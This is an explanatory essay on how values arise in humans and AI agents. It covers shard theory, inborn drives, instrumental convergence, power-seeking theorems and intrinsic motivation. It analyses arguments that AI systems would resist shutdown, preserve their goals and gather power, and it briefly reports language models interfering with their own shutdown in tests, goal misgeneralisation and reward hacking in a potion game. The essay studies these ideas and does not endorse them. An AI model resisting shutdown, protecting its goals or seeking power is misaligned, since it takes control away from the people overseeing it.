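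Even if the estimates are right, they don't refute shard theory. Pope roughly guesses that genes explain about half the variation in people's values, because people inherit different reward circuits. Someone who finds sugar especially rewarding will probably learn to love ice cream, although no gene encodes anything about ice cream. Filan pointed out that it is harder to see how genes could affect how often someone prays. Pope suggested that people may differ in how rewarding they find awe, which is possible but speculative.

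Miller's better argument is that genetic influence often increases as children grow up, when it should shrink if genes only set up some rewards before birth and experience then took over. One review put the heritability of intelligence at about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood, and another study found that helpfulness became more heritable between the ages of two and seven.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks that learning from inborn rewards would produce this pattern. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he argues that these rewards keep acting throughout life. Adults change jobs, move house and meet new people, so they try many ways of living and settle into those that suit their own rewards. Parents have much less influence than they might expect. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts gets that reward at once, perhaps thousands of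 times a day, whereas parents can praise only what they notice. Byrnes allows that some early learning lasts, such as accents and certain phobias.

Miller also argues that researchers should begin with the problem that a behaviour evolved to solve. On this view, sexual jealousy and mate preferences are specialised adaptations, some of which appear only at puberty or parenthood. Turner and Pope doubt that genes could build these adaptations directly, because each brain forms its concepts in its own way. If genes can't specify where a particular brain will store the idea of death, they can't attach a ready-made fear to it. Miller replies that genes also build hearts and lungs without a finished example to copy, by relying on regular features of the world. Lungs need air to grow properly, for example, but we don't describe their growth as learning.

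That comparison does not fully answer Turner and Pope, because lungs grow in the same place in everyone, whereas the idea of death may not form in the same place. But the rats show that genes can influence how animals respond to learned things without specifying those things in advance. The remaining disagreement is about how many such mechanisms people have, which twin studies can't determine.

### Byrnes's social drives

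Byrnes proposes more inborn machinery than Pope and Turner's juice example suggests. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, and a steering part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. It places the inborn drives in the steering part, much as Panksepp placed his emotional systems deep in the brain. An inborn drive produces reward, and a desire is a learned idea that became attractive because it was active just before a reward. Byrnes thinks people probably have dozens of inborn drives.

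In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes suggests that a single circuit produces four kinds of social reward. The kind a person feels depends on whether they see someone else as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that other person is thinking about them.

| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy: I want them to be happy | Approval: I want them to like and admire me |
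| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude: I want them to suffer | Provocation: I want to pick a fight |

People can feel sympathy for a friend who is out of sight, but a simple reward circuit could not produce that feeling. Byrnes illustrates the problem with spiders. Genes can build a circuit that reacts to the sight of a big spider, but not one that directly detects a hidden spider nearby. If only the sight were unpleasant, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. Byrnes therefore proposes that the brain learns to predict the inborn reaction and that these predictions can themselves trigger reward. Thinking about a hidden spider is then unpleasant, as is thinking about a friend suffering in another city.

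This would make compassion less crude than a liking for smiles, but not entirely admirable. Because another person's suffering is unpleasant, people can gain relief by helping, looking away, or deciding that the sufferer is an enemy. Byrnes thinks the desire for approval is part of what stops people from doing the last two, since most like to imagine others admiring their kindness. The drive behind compassion can respond even to things that may not suffer, such as teddy bears.

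*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* supports this account with rodent studies in which groups of cells in the hypothalamus control inborn social reactions. But the particular human circuit is still a hypothesis, and Byrnes says several separate circuits could have served the same function.

A rival explanation is that people learn to be kind, without any inborn sympathy, because they usually get something back. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have passed on norms since early in human history. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes also prefers a cultural explanation to the view that people inherit mechanisms specialised for following rules. But praise can teach only people who find it rewarding or who get something else they want along with it. Byrnes points to high-functioning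 sociopaths, who face the same praise and blame as everyone else but don't come to care about other people as most do. This suggests that social feedback isn't enough without the right inborn rewards, though sociopaths may also differ from other people in other ways.

### One species or billions of lives

Yudkowsky uses evolution as a warning about AI. Evolution selected human ancestors for reproductive success alone, yet it produced people who use contraception. Training an AI hard on some target might likewise produce a system with a different goal.

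Pope thinks AI training is better compared to learning within a person's lifetime than to evolution. Training adjusts an AI's network directly, as learning adjusts a brain, whereas evolution can change brains only through genes. Evolution shaped people's reward circuits and ways of learning, and each person's values then formed during their own life. Anyone who knew a person's rewards, way of learning and surroundings would learn nothing more about that person's values from evolution. Pope adds that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so none of them could value it and selection could not favour people who did.

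The contraception example is also less clear than it looks. Foragers kept their families small long before modern contraception, sometimes by infanticide or neglect, and most people today still want sex and care about children, as their ancestors did. Selection also never had one fixed target for traits, whereas a developer can reward the same behaviour throughout training. For example, selection favoured dark peppered moths when factory soot made them harder for birds to see, then favoured light ones again once the air was cleaner.

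Pope argues that people's values are closely related to what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs, for example, would be unlikely to use great power to get rid of them. But people don't simply want reward, since most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless reward and killed someone they loved. Pope therefore does not conclude that training makes a learner value the training target itself. He also argues that human learning has happened billions of times and can be studied, while the human species evolved only once. He initially gave human learning about 60% of the weight in predicting how an AI's values relate to its training, and evolution about 4%. He later shifted a good deal of weight to results from machine learning.

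Critics answer that these billions of people share the same basic reward system and brain design, so they are no more independent of one another than mammals that inherited a trait from the same ancestor. A billion parents who love their children show that human rewards reliably produce parental love, but not what other rewards would produce. Pope grants that people cover only a tiny part of the range of possible minds, but replies that the single case of evolution covers even less.

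The heritability studies slightly support Pope's argument. If people inherit different reward circuits, comparing those people can show how a change in reward alters values, at least within the human range. But a trained AI may be well outside that range, and learning from human text gives it a source of values that doesn't depend on its rewards alone.

Suppose a machine grows up beside Ana and Ben and learns as well as they do, but its only inborn reward comes from finishing puzzles. Shard theory predicts that it will value puzzles, and perhaps Ben too if he often helps with them. Miller would expect it to lack jealousy and parental feeling however long it lived among people, because it has none of the adaptations that produce them. On Yudkowsky's view, it would have no reason to acquire the rest of human values, and with enough power it might fill the world with whichever puzzle suited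 it best.

Byrnes and the shard theorists Pope and Turner differ about what would happen if Ben lost interest in puzzles. Byrnes thinks people unlearn a desire that stops predicting reward. On his view, the machine should gradually stop caring about Ben, whereas Ana's sympathy would go on rewarding her. Pope and Turner allow that a learner that can plan may protect what it already values, so the machine might still seek Ben out.

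## Values that follow from having any goal

A machine that cared only about solving puzzles would not fear death, but it would have a reason to keep running, because it couldn't solve puzzles once switched off. The same is true of a machine that cared only about curing malaria or counting grains of sand. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different terminal goals have reasons to pursue the same few means. If this idea is right, an agent could acquire some values without inheriting them from mammals or learning them from humans.

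*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. Its example, which *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes at length, is a robot built to play chess. Without special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for people's safety. It would do these things without being programmed to, because they would help it win at chess.

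Bostrom later listed five things that almost any agent would have reason to pursue: its own survival, the preservation of its goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The puzzle machine already shows why survival is useful. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal to making as few as possible, because the change would probably lead to fewer paperclips. Better thinking and technology would help it find and carry out better plans, and most plans need resources such as money, energy or computing time.

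The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that AI systems might seek power because power is useful for most objectives, wherever the objectives came from. A common objection is that people seek power because evolution favoured those who did, and AI systems don't share that history. Carlsmith replies that his argument doesn't depend on machines resembling people. He takes more seriously a different version of the objection, which is that developers might find it fairly easy to train systems not to seek power if they tried, an effort that had no counterpart in human evolution.

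Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* points out that Bostrom's thesis also combines two claims that need separate support. One is that power or resources would be useful to have, and the other is that an agent will probably pursue them. *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, gives the example of becoming a billionaire. It would help most people achieve their aims, but few try, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. Similarly, an agent that wants only to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by improving its mind first. Hardly anyone denies that power is useful, so the dispute is about whether agents will pursue it.

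### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of this dispute with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. (Alex Turner later helped develop shard theory.) In a simple illustration of their argument, a robot can either let its owner shut it down or stay on and walk down a corridor to one of three rooms, where it will remain for good.

```
            ┌── shut down ─── off
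 choice ────┤
            │                             ┌── library
            └── stay on ───── corridor ───┼── workshop

└── garden
```

Only where the robot ends up counts toward its goal. Suppose the four final outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, in some order. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, and each is a different goal.

| Outcome worth 3 points | Number of goals | Best first move |
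|---|---|---|
| Off | 6 | Shut down |
| Library | 6 | Stay on |
| Workshop | 6 | Stay on |
| Garden | 6 | Stay on |

Eighteen of the 24 goals favour staying on, although the robot may not care about running for its own sake. It stays on because it can't reach the library once it is off. With 99 rooms, 99% of goals would favour staying on.

The proof doesn't depend on these particular point values. If being off is best under some goal, swapping the points for "off" with the points for the library produces a goal under which the library is best, so the robot should stay on. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, and goals that favour shutdown can never be in the majority.

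The theorem extends this idea to worlds that involve chance and to agents that end up moving in cycles instead of staying in one place. Roughly, it applies when the long-run outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with the same structure but different states. Then, however the rewards are first assigned, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the action with more outcomes as favour the other. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, at a moment when a ghost will kill the player if he goes left. Staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open, so most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual scoring.

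By the same count, 18 of the 24 goals favour avoiding the garden. Shutdown is special only because it closes off every other outcome. Suppose the robot could choose one of five farewell messages before shutting down, and staying on led only to the garden. If its goal could depend on which message it left, there would be six final outcomes, and five-sixths of goals would favour shutdown. The theorem supports keeping options open, and it supports survival only where surviving keeps more options open.

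### Why trained systems may be different

The theorem assumes that the agent always acts optimally for its goal, in a world with a finite number of states that it can fully observe. Trained systems rarely act optimally in complicated settings. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but expect their main conclusions to still hold.

The agent must also care about the distant future. If the robot cared only about the next moment, it would compare being off with being in the corridor, and goals drawn without favouring either state would split evenly between the two.

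Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. Clark reports that Turner and Tadepalli showed in 2022 that the tendency extends to many imperfect decision-makers whose objectives can be redirected. A year later, Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent that has learned some goal compatible with its training would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Both results are mathematical, so they don't establish whether any actual system has learned such a goal.

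A bigger problem is that the theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, and developers don't choose goals at random. Suppose they reward the robot for stopping when asked, and that this makes each of the six goals favouring shutdown ten times as likely to emerge as each of the other 18. The weights are then 60 to 18, which gives the robot a 77% chance of letting its owner shut it down. Three-quarters of the possible goals still favour staying on, but that is no longer a good guide to what the robot will do. Other kinds of training could raise the chance of staying on above 75%.

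The theorem may also not cover the kind of goals that a trained system acquires. It assumes that an agent cares about which states of the world it visits, but a trained system might care about how it acts, such as never disobeying an order to stop. And if Pope and Turner are right that learners come to value things other than the reward they were trained on, we can't infer a system's goals from the developer's reward function. People who train an agent usually know something about its goals, so the theorem is less useful to them than to someone who knows nothing about those goals.

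### Gallow's objection

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are drawn at random, and argues that surprisingly little follows. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and gives each way the world could turn out a number for how much Sia wants it. The numbers are independent, and each is as likely to fall above a common average as below it. Sia chooses the option with the highest expected value.

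If Sia has only two options and no later choices to make, it is equally likely to prefer either. The same is true of a choice between stopping now and running on without deciding anything again. Gallow finds three biases in more complicated cases.

Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. An option with one certain result might be very good or very bad to Sia, whereas the value of an option with many possible results is an average, so it usually falls near the middle. The certain option is therefore more often the best, and also more often the worst. The effect can be small: in one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia chooses among three options with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

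Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose that if it keeps its present desires, it can later choose either *a* or *b*, but if it changes them, it will certainly choose *a*. Keeping them gives it the better of two random numbers, while changing them gives it only one. If all three numbers are drawn in the same way, keeping its desires is the better choice two-thirds of the time.

Finally, Sia favours actions that lead to more choices later. In a game Gallow calls "Take or Wait?", each day Sia can take that day's prize and end the game, or wait for the next one. With five prizes, the first is the best only one time in five, so Sia usually waits. This is another form of the robot's problem, and Gallow and Turner agree about it.

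Gallow doesn't find a general bias towards survival, because an action that could lead to more choices may also be more dangerous. Suppose Sia can either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. If the game lasts at most ten rounds, Sia has eleven plans, one for each number of rounds from zero to ten. If it is equally likely to adopt any of these plans, it has a ten-in-eleven chance of playing the first round, although each round has a one-in-six chance of killing it.

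Even a real bias toward an outcome may not make it likely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) argues that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose survival than death. A living agent can usually do nothing, and so bring about whatever would have happened if it had died. Survival therefore keeps every option that death leaves and usually adds others, and adding options can't make the best one worse. The same argument applies to free information, since an agent can always ignore it.

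The disagreement comes from different assumptions about what Sia might care about. Tarsney treats "alive but idle" and "dead" as the same outcome if the rest of the world is the same. Gallow lets Sia care about the difference, in which case Sia can't achieve every outcome of its death by staying alive and idle. Gallow's approach is more general, but few of the goals that people give machines concern whether the machine is idle or off. For a goal such as curing malaria, Tarsney's approach is more realistic.

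Tarsney also accepts that instrumental convergence has a serious limit. Most real choices open some possibilities and close off others, such as a choice between more money and more time. Often nobody can say which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

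Clark answers Gallow with an argument that doesn't depend on random goals. If a goal takes time to achieve, stopping too early makes the agent less likely to achieve it, whatever other goals it might have had. This is right, and it identifies the most important condition, which is that the goal takes time. But it shows only that the agent has a reason to keep running, not how strong that reason is compared with the downsides of resisting shutdown. Clark concedes that we can't predict what the agent will do without knowing the strength of that reason.

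In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online discussion of a draft, Gallow suggested that anyone who objects to his results should object to how he assigns probabilities to Sia's possible desires, and he asked critics which distribution they would use instead. We may have no good answer until we know how a system was built and trained. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) likewise concludes that some arguments for power-seeking may depend heavily on technical assumptions about a system's architecture.

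In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. According to the abstract, they argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to its ends, because it no longer has that goal. They may be right about what rationality requires, but an agent that judges each action by its expected effect on its present goal will still count a change of goal as a loss beforehand. Whether an agent resists such a change therefore depends on how it makes decisions.

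### Does an agent need a drive to survive?

Heylighen thinks these arguments misdescribe AI systems, which don't have to keep rebuilding themselves as organisms do. Natural selection has given organisms internal checks that steer them away from danger before it kills them. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Heylighen traces all values to such checks, the earliest of which was a cell membrane that let food in and kept toxins out.

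An AI system produces answers for people rather than producing its own parts. Data centre staff keep it supplied with electricity, and the program would stop if the supply failed. Heylighen adds that organisms compete for resources, whereas people select AI systems for being useful. He therefore expects AI systems to flatter their users rather than try to dominate them.

These are good reasons to doubt that intelligence alone would make an AI system value survival for its own sake. But a system can have an instrumental reason to survive without having a drive to survive. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, makes this point using Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, meaning what is needed *if* some end is to be achieved. A bed has no purpose of its own, but it must bear people's weight if they are to sleep on it. Likewise, if a user asks an AI system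 to run an experiment for a month, something has to keep running for a month. Heylighen himself accepts that AI systems can form goals that serve the ones their users give them, and the argument for instrumental convergence depends only on that.

Selecting agents for usefulness may even encourage self-preservation. Chin (2026) notes in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that an agent is no use for a long project if it gives up at the first setback. Developers therefore have good reason to reward persistence, and a persistent agent may treat an order to stop as another obstacle.

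Heylighen also applies his argument about having too many options to consider to a machine that tries to remove every obstacle to making paperclips. The machine would have to deal with termites, earthquakes, software bugs, meteorites and endless other obstacles. He says language models avoid this problem by considering only steps that seem plausible in light of human writing, which don't include feeding people into a paperclip factory.

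This shows that no agent can find the best of all possible plans, but an agent can find a useful plan without finding the best one. Heylighen estimates that choosing the best move in chess would mean considering about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, yet chess programs beat the best human players without doing so. An agent that reads a message saying it will be shut down halfway through a job doesn't have to consider irrelevant possibilities to see that it won't finish. Human writing also doesn't make the idea of staying around to finish a job seem implausible. Some language models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, though this alone doesn't establish why.

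However, Heylighen is right that an animal tries to stay alive whatever else it is doing, whereas an instrumental reason to keep running disappears when the job is finished or someone else can finish it. A system that protects itself during one task doesn't have a lasting preference for survival. It comes closer if it pursues a goal for years, or if every task it receives gives it the same reason to keep running.

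### How means become ends

People first want money for what it buys, but some go on wanting more long after they have more than they could spend. Learning from reward can explain this, much as it explained why Ana came to value Ben's company. If a child often uses coins to buy sweets, the coins become attractive in themselves. As long as the child can still buy sweets with them, a child who wants coins for their own sake does just as well as one who wants them only for sweets, so nothing corrects the extra desire.

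The desire for status may develop in the same way, since admired people get more help and better partners. It is a less clear example than the desire for money, which nobody is born with, because Byrnes thinks people have an inborn drive for approval.

Evolution also turned means into ends, as in Yudkowsky's example of sugar. Heylighen describes a related problem in human institutions, where people judged by an indicator start to pursue it instead of what it was supposed to measure. For instance, teachers judged by exam results may teach to the test. But a teacher might do this only to keep a job, without caring about exam results, so such cases don't show that the means has become a terminal value.

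A learner that can plan has less need to value a means for its own sake. For example, an agent might open chests in a series of mazes, where fetching a key takes one minute and the key turns out to be useless in 5% of mazes. If the agent always fetches the key, it wastes an average of three seconds per maze, so planning whether to fetch it in each maze saves time only if the planning takes less than three seconds. If keys were useless in 40% of mazes, the limit would be 24 seconds. A simple liking for keys therefore works best when keys are nearly always useful and planning is slow or unreliable. An agent that plans quickly and well gains nothing from the liking, which would only make it waste time on useless keys.

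There is some evidence that this happens in trained agents. Fourie describes a failure called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced an example by rewarding an agent for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce, so collecting every key was always a good idea. In mazes with more keys than chests, the agent still tended to collect keys it had no use for.

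This looks very much like a means that has become an end, and it happened without any human example to copy. But the agent was a small network with little ability to plan, and it was playing a simple game. It may have had only a habit of moving towards keys, which is narrower than a value. We can't tell from this result whether a more capable system would start to value money, computing power or its own survival in the same way.

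An agent that learned to like some means early in training, when it planned badly, might keep that liking after its planning improved. Byrnes and the shard theorists would disagree about whether the liking would last, just as they disagree about whether the puzzle machine would lose interest in Ben. If the agent could protect its liking, it might act like a rich person who loves money and avoids anyone who could talk them out of loving it.

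Survival could become a terminal value in the same way, but only if the agent had opportunities during training to keep itself running and doing so led to reward. An agent that never had any influence over its own shutdown couldn't learn to value survival from reward. It could still work out, when someone first tried to shut it down, that it needed to keep running to finish its task.

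## Values that help an agent learn

A child can learn to want coins for their own sake, but animals seem to want some kinds of knowledge from the start. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes hungry rats that explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and monkeys that pressed a bar just to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring brings rewards. A learned reward also loses its appeal unless it keeps leading to the original one, whereas exploring stays attractive. Both findings count against an influential early theory that animals learn to enjoy exploring because it leads to food. Curiosity is therefore probably an inborn terminal value in these animals. If evolution built it in, wanting to explore for its own sake must have some advantage, which other learners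 might share.

### Why not reward only success?

A designer who wants a machine to collect worms would naturally reward it for each worm. Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed a way to find out whether another reward would work better. Their optimal-reward framework separates the reward that an agent learns from and the standard by which a designer, or natural selection, judges its whole life. An outer search tries many reward functions. For each one, it runs agents through whole lifetimes of learning in randomly chosen environments and measures their success. It then keeps the reward function whose agents did best:

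```
best reward function = the r that maximises E[ F(h) ]

h = the history of one lifetime spent learning from r
F = the success of that lifetime, such as worms eaten
E = the average over environments and lifetimes
```

The best reward function can't do worse than rewarding success alone, because that is always one of the candidates. Singh and colleagues used a simulated bird in three short corridors to test whether another reward function could do better. A worm lies at the far end of one corridor, and the bird can't see it until they are on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird builds a model of its world and plans with it, but it doesn't remember which corridors it has just found empty.

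The researchers let the search combine two rewards, one for eating and one for novelty. The novelty reward was 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action earns 0 if the bird last took it in that situation one step ago, 0.5 if two steps ago, and 0.99 if a hundred steps ago. The table shows the average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

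| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best combination found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms ate almost none. It usually got stuck because its model kept predicting food where the bird had found food before. The best combination of rewards gave novelty nearly seven times as much weight as eating, which made the bird search the corridors systematically.

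The researchers included the novelty reward because they expected it to help, so curiosity did not originate in the search. But the search set the reward's weight, which could have been zero or even negative.

The advantage depends on the agent's limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, let the bird see the worm but varied how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved at random whatever its reward. With eight steps of planning, it could reach the worm from anywhere, so no reward worked better than one for eating alone. Between these extremes, rewarding novelty helped a lot, in some cases as much as letting the bird plan two steps further. When the worm was hidden, a bird with the best reward ate about once every 13 steps in the long run, compared with about once every 9 for a bird that kept track of the corridors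 it had already checked.

Valuing novelty for its own sake therefore helps an agent whose planning is too limited for its surroundings. A perfect planner would still look for hidden worms, but only to eat them. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue similarly that an agent with a full understanding of the world would do best to want only descendants, while one without it benefits from also wanting food and sex. Yudkowsky's explanation of why people have so many desires relies on the same limitation. No real agent can plan for everything that matters to it, so this limitation is probably very common. However, agents with different limits would benefit from different rewards.

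### Curiosity and random noise

The bird's novelty reward depends on what it has done recently, not on what it has learned. *Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two other rewards that engineers use. One is for surprise and can be the agent's prediction error, the difference between what it predicted and what happened. The other is for learning progress and can be how much that error has fallen.

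Suppose an agent can watch either a lamp that lights on every third press of a switch or a screen that turns black or white at random. The agent's error is the square of the probability it gave to the wrong outcome. It starts by giving each outcome a 50% chance, for an error of 0.25. It can learn the lamp's pattern, but no agent can get its average error on the screen below 0.25.

| Visit | Error on the lamp | Progress on the lamp | Error on the screen | Progress on the screen |
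|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | – | 0.25 | – |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0 |

If the agent is rewarded for prediction error, it will lose interest in the lamp as it comes to understand it and will then stare at the screen indefinitely. If it is rewarded for progress, it will prefer the lamp until there is nothing left to learn, then look for something else. Schmidhuber's theory of beauty relies on the same idea. However, an agent rewarded for progress may give up on a difficult subject before it starts to improve.

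*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) discusses another option, empowerment, which measures how much control an agent's actions give it over what happens next. An agent in the middle of an open grid can move to any of four squares, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. In a corner, two of its four moves hit a wall and leave it in place, so it has three possible outcomes and about 1.6 bits. A screen that changes at random adds no empowerment because the agent can't control it. An agent rewarded for empowerment would value keeping its options open as an end in itself, whereas instrumental convergence gives it a reason to do so only as a means to other goals. But Belikov points out that it might stay in a small area where it can switch between many states, so empowerment alone doesn't necessarily make an agent explore widely.

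### Playing with empty boxes

Singh and colleagues also found that something like play can be useful. They put an agent in a small grid with two boxes, whose positions changed from one lifetime to the next. The boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps. For the next 10,000, every closed box contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box.

The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one rewarded eating, as expected, but it also penalized opening a box slightly less than anything else the agent could do while hungry (−0.01 instead of −0.05). The agent therefore spent the first half of its life running between empty boxes and opening them, so it already knew what to do when food appeared. Some other reward functions made it open boxes even more often, but then it didn't stop to eat.

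In this experiment, food came from opening boxes in every lifetime, and the best reward captured this constant. The agent learned where the boxes were. If evolution works similarly, inborn rewards should favour activities that are useful almost everywhere, and animals should learn the local details. This could explain why animals as different as bees and octopuses play with objects.

### Boredom

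Reinforcement theory predicts that an animal will do more of whatever brings a reward. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* contrasts this with habituation, in which an animal responds less to a repeated stimulus over time. Boredom can be thought of as habituation that makes an agent stop using one source of reward and look for another.

Suppose a bush yields 8 berries in the first minute, 4 in the second and 2 in the third, and the next bush is two minutes' walk away. An animal that leaves each bush after one minute gets 8 berries every three minutes, or about 2.7 a minute. It does best by leaving after two minutes, which gets it 3 a minute, while leaving after three gets it 2.8. An animal that can't work this out could do just as well if it got bored with each bush after about two minutes. But if the bushes never ran out, getting bored would only mean it gathered fewer berries.

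Yudkowsky thinks an agent without human boredom would end up repeating one option. He is right about a world that stays the same, but in the corridors the worm kept moving, so the bird never finished exploring and benefited from disliking repetition throughout its life.

Such an agent wouldn't necessarily share human boredom. The simulated bird got bored with searching the same corridor but never with worms. People can also tire of what they were searching for, and the simulation gives no reason to expect that in other agents.

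### Discontent

People get used to improvements in their lives and keep comparing what they have with some standard, although both habits make them less happy. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used simulations to ask what these habits might be good for. They gave agents a reward that depended on expectations and comparisons as well as on what the agents obtained. These agents were less happy than ordinary ones, but they learned faster. (Happiness here is a number in a simulation, not a feeling.)

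Suppose an agent catches 5 fish a day in one pool and has never tried a second pool, which it initially values at zero. If its reward is the number of fish it catches, the familiar pool looks better, so it stays. If its reward is the number of fish it catches minus the number it expects, the familiar pool gives it a reward of zero once it expects 5 fish, and soon looks no better than the second pool. The agent may then try the second pool and find that it can catch 8 fish there.

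The box experiment shows a simpler kind of discontent. Among the rewards that depended only on whether the agent had just eaten, the best one included a small penalty for every hungry step. This made an action that the agent had tried without success look slightly worse than one it hadn't tried, so it kept trying new things.

Discontent can also make an agent do worse. Dubey and colleagues found that their agents did badly when nothing limited the comparisons, and when there were too many similar options. If every pool yields about 5 fish, for instance, an agent that is always dissatisfied wastes its time walking between them. Discontent is therefore useful when there are better options that an agent hasn't found, but it also makes the agent leave the best option once it has found it.

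### Enough water, enough salt

Curiosity and discontent push an agent towards something new or better, but many bodily needs have a right amount. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward as movement towards that amount. They treat the state of the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each quantity that the body regulates, such as water or temperature. An animal's "drive", *D*, is the distance between that point and the ideal one. In the simplest version, this is ordinary straight-line distance:

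```
D = √[ (h₁* − h₁)² + (h₂* − h₂)² + ... ]

reward = D before − D after

h = present level of a quantity     h* = ideal level
```

Suppose an animal is 4 units short of water and 3 short of salt, so *D* is √(16 + 9) = 5. If it drinks 4 units of water, *D* falls to 3 and the reward is 2. If it then drinks the same amount again, it has 4 units too much, *D* rises back to 5, and the reward is −2. The same drink can be good or bad, depending on the body's state. This fits the behavior of the rats that fled from very salty water until they were short of salt. The formula does not specify how the brain adjusts what it has already learned when the body's needs change, and *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends the theory to cover this.

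Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking this kind of reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable. An animal therefore gains nothing by starving itself for the pleasure of eating afterwards. If *D* rises from 0 to 5 and then falls back to 0, the rewards are −5 and +5, which cancel out. If the animal also values a reward one step later at 90% of its worth, the total is −5 + 4.5 = −0.5, so it loses by starving itself.

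Any agent that has to keep some quantity within limits, such as a robot that regulates its battery charge and temperature, has a use for rewards like these. The ideal levels depend on how a body works, so an unrelated agent could share the general form of this value without wanting water or salt. It would want enough of each thing instead of as much as possible, unlike the machines in many arguments about power-seeking. But it might still store supplies, because Keramati and Gutkin's model also explains how animals learn to act before a shortage. Language models currently have little use for such a value because, as Heylighen points out, people keep them running.

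### Choosing which potion to make

Many programs explore because engineers gave them a reward for curiosity, so their exploration isn't evidence that curiosity emerged on its own. Language models are a better place to look for curiosity that nobody programmed. During pretraining, a model can't choose what it reads, so it gains nothing from wanting to explore. If it later behaves curiously, it may have learned this from human writing or from later training.

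*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five language models in a game about making potions. Each model played 50 times. Each of six potions required two or four ingredients in the right order. After a short practice, players had 144 turns to try making any potion they liked, followed by a test on all six. The test was a surprise, and nobody had offered the people anything for learning the recipes, so those who learned them did so largely out of interest.

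| Player | Correct during free choice | Correct in the test | Chose the same potion again |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Centaur, trained on psychology experiments | 26% | 17% | 35% |

GPT-5's median score in the test was about 17%, which is what a player who knows only one of the six recipes would get. It typically found one recipe and kept making that potion. People made more mistakes because they kept trying potions they hadn't mastered, but they learned more.

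Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5's behaviour as reward hacking, meaning it exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. That seems harsh, because nobody had asked GPT-5 to learn all the recipes, and repeating one that worked was sensible if it took its task to be making potions successfully. But nobody had asked the people to learn the recipes either, and many did anyway.

The difference was hard to remove. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step raised its test score only to 32%, and telling it to act like a student in a psychology study had almost no effect. GPT-5.4, a later model that played through the same kind of web page as the human participants, also tended to repeat its choices, even when they failed.

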